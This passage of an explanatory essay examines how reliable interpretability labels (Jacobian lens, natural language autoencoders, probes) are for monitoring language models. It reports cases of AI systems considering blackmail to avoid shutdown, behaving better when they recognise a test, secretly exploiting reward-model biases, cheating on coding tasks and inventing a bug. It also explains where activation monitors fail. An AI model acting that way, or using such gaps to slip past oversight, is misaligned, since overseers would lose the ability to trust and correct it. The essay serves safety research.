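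Replacing a dog's value along d with the cat's subtracts (1, 1) from the state (1, 0), giving (0, −1), so the network outputs "cat". The label predicts this result, although the network never uses d to tell dogs from cats. Copying the cat's whole state would reveal the problem, because the second entry would stay at 0 and the output would not change. In the Dallas experiment, copying the whole state at the city's name did change the answer. This makes a dormant pathway less likely there but doesn't rule it out, because the copy could work through other parts of the state.

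In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found that an edit can make a model use information it would otherwise skip. They trained small transformers that run the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one of these models, a relation's state changes after the model has used it. When the researchers put this later, "consumed" state where the model was about to use the relation, the model skipped it, and accuracy on that step was 9 percent. Adding a single direction, estimated from the difference between unused and consumed states, raised accuracy to 94 percent, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. The consumed state still contained the relation, so an edit that happened to include such a direction could make dormant information look as if the model had been using it.

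Ablation can also understate a unit's effect when a backup component takes over. Suppose neurons A and B both have activation 1 for dogs, and later layers use the larger of the two. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the network's information about dogs. A backup may also be inactive until the first unit is removed, so recordings of normal activity would not reveal it. Ablating units together can uncover such cases. So can removing one unit while holding the rest of the network at its original values, because the backup then cannot activate in response.

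A swap can also fail because it uses the wrong direction. On questions about antonyms, Zahedi and colleagues' swaps succeeded for at most 6 percent of word pairs, but copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word succeeded for 80 percent. The state contained the necessary information, but the lens vectors did not capture it. A failed swap therefore means little unless a stronger edit at the same place has worked. Han and colleagues followed this standard and drew no conclusion from their interventions, which had failed their own validity checks.

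### Does rebuilding a state show that its description is true?

Testing each label by intervention takes work, so a test that scores descriptions automatically would be useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) offers one. The method trains two language models together. The verbalizer receives a state h and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the state. Training rewards descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

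The verbalizer in effect searches all possible texts for one whose reconstruction lies nearest to the state. This is nearest-text labeling with no fixed list of words and a learned measure of closeness. Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the descriptions preserve about 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the states of three Claude models.

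Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the state. They imagine a description whose first half lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and whose second half interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score much, and training would not directly favor the true version.

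Some evidence supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Chalnev, who developed the same idea independently. His descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same states. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases where the reconstruction depends on a phrase whose content is false.

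Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input text one at a time to test how much each contributes to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score is sensitive to truth. But deleting false claims on a related topic hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, as we would expect if the score rewards closeness. The trends were noisy, the test covered no claims about the model's reasoning, and the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

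Defenders can reply that the descriptions are often informative in practice. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that they become more informative as the reconstruction improves. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They applied the method to the difference between each model's states and those of the original model, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. This is much better evidence than a reconstruction score, because the researchers knew the right answer and the autoencoder's training did not depend on it.

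The other reply is that the reconstructor makes interventions easier. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed that word in the description to "mouse", reconstructed a state from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two states. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the state, but they point out that it comes from the steering and not from the reconstruction score. They propose the same procedure as a routine check. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, researchers can steer with the difference and see whether the model's behavior matches the edited claim.

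This check leaves some of the wording untested. In another experiment, the researchers changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, and steering with the difference changed the model's outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description reveals what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing the task's instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way. To choose between these explanations, we would need an edit for which they predict different behavior.

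## When overseers rely on labels

Testing a label by intervention can take hundreds of runs. Someone who reviews thousands of transcripts for signs of misbehavior can't do that for every label, and an automatic monitor may receive only the label. Overseers still want labels because a model's output doesn't always reveal what it has detected. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the older Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. So a model that rarely mentions tests may still recognize them, and may behave better in a test than in real use.

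### What lens readings found in safety audits

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits that used the Jacobian lens, which labels a state with the words that state tends to make the model say. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens returned "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also returned "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognized the situation as a test.

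Gurnee and colleagues tested this last interpretation by removing the directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the model's states. The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognizing the test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, because the model still refused in the large majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

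The intervention supports only the interpretation about the test. The only evidence that the model considered blackmail is still the words "leverage" and "threat". In the other audits too, interventions support some findings, while others rest only on words like these.

| Model and situation | Words in the readout | Support beyond the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reading the emails | "fake", "fictional" | removing the directions changed its behavior |
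| Haiku 4.5 after training to reflect on ethics | "ethical", "honestly" | removing the directions undid much of the training's effect |
| Model trained to please flawed reward models | "reward", "bias" | neither word appeared in a model without this training |
| Model that learned to cheat on coding tasks | "fake", "secretly", "trick" | almost no such words in a model without this training |
| Opus 4.5 reading false search results | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | it left the results out of its answer |
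| Opus 4.6 inventing a software bug | "panic", "fake" | it did invent the bug |

The Haiku result has the most complete evidence. The researchers interrupted the model during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarize an agent's progress from a transcript in which the agent had invented a software bug. The model's dishonesty score, where 0 is a full admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, the removal made both models more deceptive and reversed only part of the improvement from training.

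The evidence for "reward" and "bias" is weaker. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training. The researchers studied a model that had learned that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and that it should exploit these biases and hide this from users. Both words were among the lens's top 25 even for requests like "What is 17 times 23?". The comparison model shows that the words don't appear in every model, but they could reflect what the studied model had learned about reward models rather than a goal.

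In the coding model, too, part of the signal may come from exposure to text about cheating. Words about deception already appeared after it had trained on invented documents about cheating, before it was rewarded for cheating. They became more common once it learned to cheat and less common after safety training. Counting how often the model cheats with the directions removed would help show whether the directions contribute to cheating or reflect that exposure.

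In both cases, the researchers also knew what they were looking for. "Reward" and "bias" appeared alongside words like "assistant", "bot" and "prompt", and an auditor who didn't know about the hidden goal could easily have overlooked them.

### A wrong name that sounds right

Labels from experts can mislead overseers too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had called it a "previous-token head", meaning that at each token it attends mainly to the one before. On 150 examples from a large collection of text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. The label may fit the sentences the earlier researchers studied, but an overseer who relied on it for other texts would be wrong more often than right.

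A name like this can pass an automatic check. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that designs experiments and explains what parts of a model do, then scored its explanations by how well they matched the published ones. Under this scoring, an agent that correctly rejects the name "previous-token head" loses points. The agent's model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorized the published findings for at least one task, so it could give the expected name even if its experiments did not support it.

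A label can also correctly describe what activates a unit and still mislead someone who acts on it. In the melanoma study, removing neurons labeled as responding to reddish skin and other artifacts did not stop a red tint from causing misclassifications.

### A warning word with an innocent explanation

A monitor that checks whether a model recognizes it is being tested might raise an alarm whenever the lens returns "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, from a demon to a poet, and "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high just before it replied. These words didn't rank high when the model answered as Claude. An alarm during the role-play would be false even though the label is accurate, because "fictional" describes the character, not a test.

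The word "fake" is even harder to interpret. In the email scenario, it seemed to describe the situation. When Opus 4.5 read the false search results, "fake" described the text, which the model was right to distrust. When Opus 4.6 invented a bug, the word described the model's own plan. Only the last case is a sign of dishonesty, but the lens lists words without indicating what they refer to. Similarly, "dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, an overdose, and the model had correctly assessed the danger to the user.

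Better lenses solve only part of this problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which fits a separate Jacobian to each of several groups of states, mostly ignores the groups that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. It found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original lens. But "fictional" isn't spurious in a roleplay, so a more accurate lens should still return it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest having a language model check the context of each alarm, which could screen out alarms raised by, for example, a conversation about novels.

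### Silence taken as evidence of absence

A word missing from the lens's list can mislead an overseer as much as a word that appears there. Gurnee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's states, to detect the past tense. They removed the part of the probe that overlapped with the strongest lens directions, so that it measured information outside the lens's readout. The model represented the tense, since past-tense sentences raised the probe's value by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

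The choice of lens can determine whether an audit finds anything. On the model trained to please flawed reward models, the logit lens returned neither "reward" nor "bias", so an auditor who used only that older method could have concluded that there was nothing to find.

The investigator in an automated audit by Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of mistake. The investigator, a language model, received six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally. It could request the lens's top 25 tokens at any position, and a judge scored its answers from 0 to 10. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. One claim was that Opus 4.6 represented the user as Russian before it read the word "vodka". The lens returned no words specific to Russian at the positions before "vodka", so the investigator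 answered that no such representation existed.

The expected answer, that it did exist, came from natural language autoencoders, which translate states into text and can also be wrong. But even if the claim was false, the lack of evidence from the lens wasn't enough to reject it. On the claims about this transcript, the investigator averaged 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the text translations. The two tools did about equally well on four of the six transcripts, although the expected answers favored the translations. The results don't measure how often people would draw the same conclusion when the lens shows no evidence.

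A lens readout with no alarming words is also weak evidence that a model has no harmful plan. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a behavior the model has practiced enough may become automatic and no longer appear in the readout. A plan may also involve a concept that has no single-token name. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient.

### How well do readings detect hidden test awareness?

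Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to score test awareness. They averaged the log-probabilities it gives to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared this score with judgments based on text translations, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. On the flagged positions and 594 others, the score had an AUROC of 0.853, where guessing would give 0.5.

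This shows that two ways of reading the same states tend to agree, but both could be wrong. Other checks give some independent support. Rewriting tests to look more like real use lowered the average score in all 11 groups of tests, and the drop was significant in eight. But only 10 of 16 groups of tests scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude.

A stronger check requires a way to tell when the model has recognized that it is being tested, without relying on another readout. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to leave a visible sign when it did so. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it on examples edited to keep the symbol in the answer but remove any discussion of tests from the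 written reasoning.

How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told about being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 percent of answers. Telling the model in the prompt that it was in an evaluation raised this to 94 percent, and telling it that it wasn't lowered it to zero. Without such a statement, the symbol mostly followed the format of the question. It appeared in nearly all answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, but in only 15 percent of answers to real users. It is therefore a better sign that the model recognizes an exam question than that it suspects someone is testing its behavior.

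The researchers read the model's states just before it began to reason. They tried 22 scores based on the probability the Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation. The table shows how well two of them predicted the symbol. One follows Anthropic's approach. The other, the best of the 22, uses a longer list of evaluation words and subtracts the score for words about deployment.

| Prompts | AUC, Anthropic-style score | AUC, best score |
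|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Even the median of 0.717 is probably optimistic, because it comes from the best of many scores. On BBH, the lens also did worse than a trivial rule that predicted the symbol from whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", which had an AUC of 0.973. The best linear probe had a lower median than the lens, at 0.661, and so did an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's states, at 0.632.

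The study's design could make the lens look worse than it is. The researchers fitted it to the original model rather than the retrained one, to keep it from learning what the symbol meant. They also read the states before the reasoning began, so they would count a miss if the model recognized the test only later. The study also covers only one model. Still, Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting, because the model relies on obvious cues and leaves a visible sign. The results therefore give little reason to expect reliable detection when a model leaves no such sign.

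### Why most alarms can be false

Even a label that detects bad cases well can produce mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and a label appears in 90 percent of bad cases and 1 percent of good ones. Among 100,000 cases, it appears in 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct.

This hypothetical label has a higher AUC than any of the lens scores above, the best of which reached 0.853. If a cutoff catches 90 percent of bad cases and 1 percent of good ones, a random bad case scores above it and a random good case below it with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. The label's AUC is therefore at least 0.89.

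AUC doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are, so it can make a monitor look more useful than it is. In the comparison with text translations, a quarter of the sampled positions were flagged, but only about 0.2 percent of positions in the full set of transcripts were. At the same AUC, a much larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false on the full set.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the example, a second check with the same error rates would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89 percent of the confirmed alarms would be correct. But if both checks react to "fictional" in roleplay, many of the false alarms will be confirmed too. The second check also misses nine more bad cases, which matters if overseers treat an unconfirmed alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

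### How developers use these tools

Developers now use readings of models' internal states, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely toward safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

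Lindsey writes that as written reasoning becomes less useful as evidence, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Text translations are one way to inspect them, but their training rewards accurate reconstruction of a state, not true descriptions. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't check a description's accuracy directly, because nobody knows in advance what the state encodes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

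Some monitors of internal states don't need a text label. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that trained probes can detect when a model is exploiting flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. These probes learn from examples of the behavior, so their names come from those examples rather than from the nearest word. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Its probes also face the same base-rate problem as any other detector.

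A readout can also lose its meaning when developers train a model against it, so Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* against rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions.

Labels are safer to use in investigations, where researchers have time to check what they suggest. During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used text translations to look for causes of unwanted behavior and checked their findings with other methods. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic, the translations helped researchers find the training data responsible, which they could examine directly.
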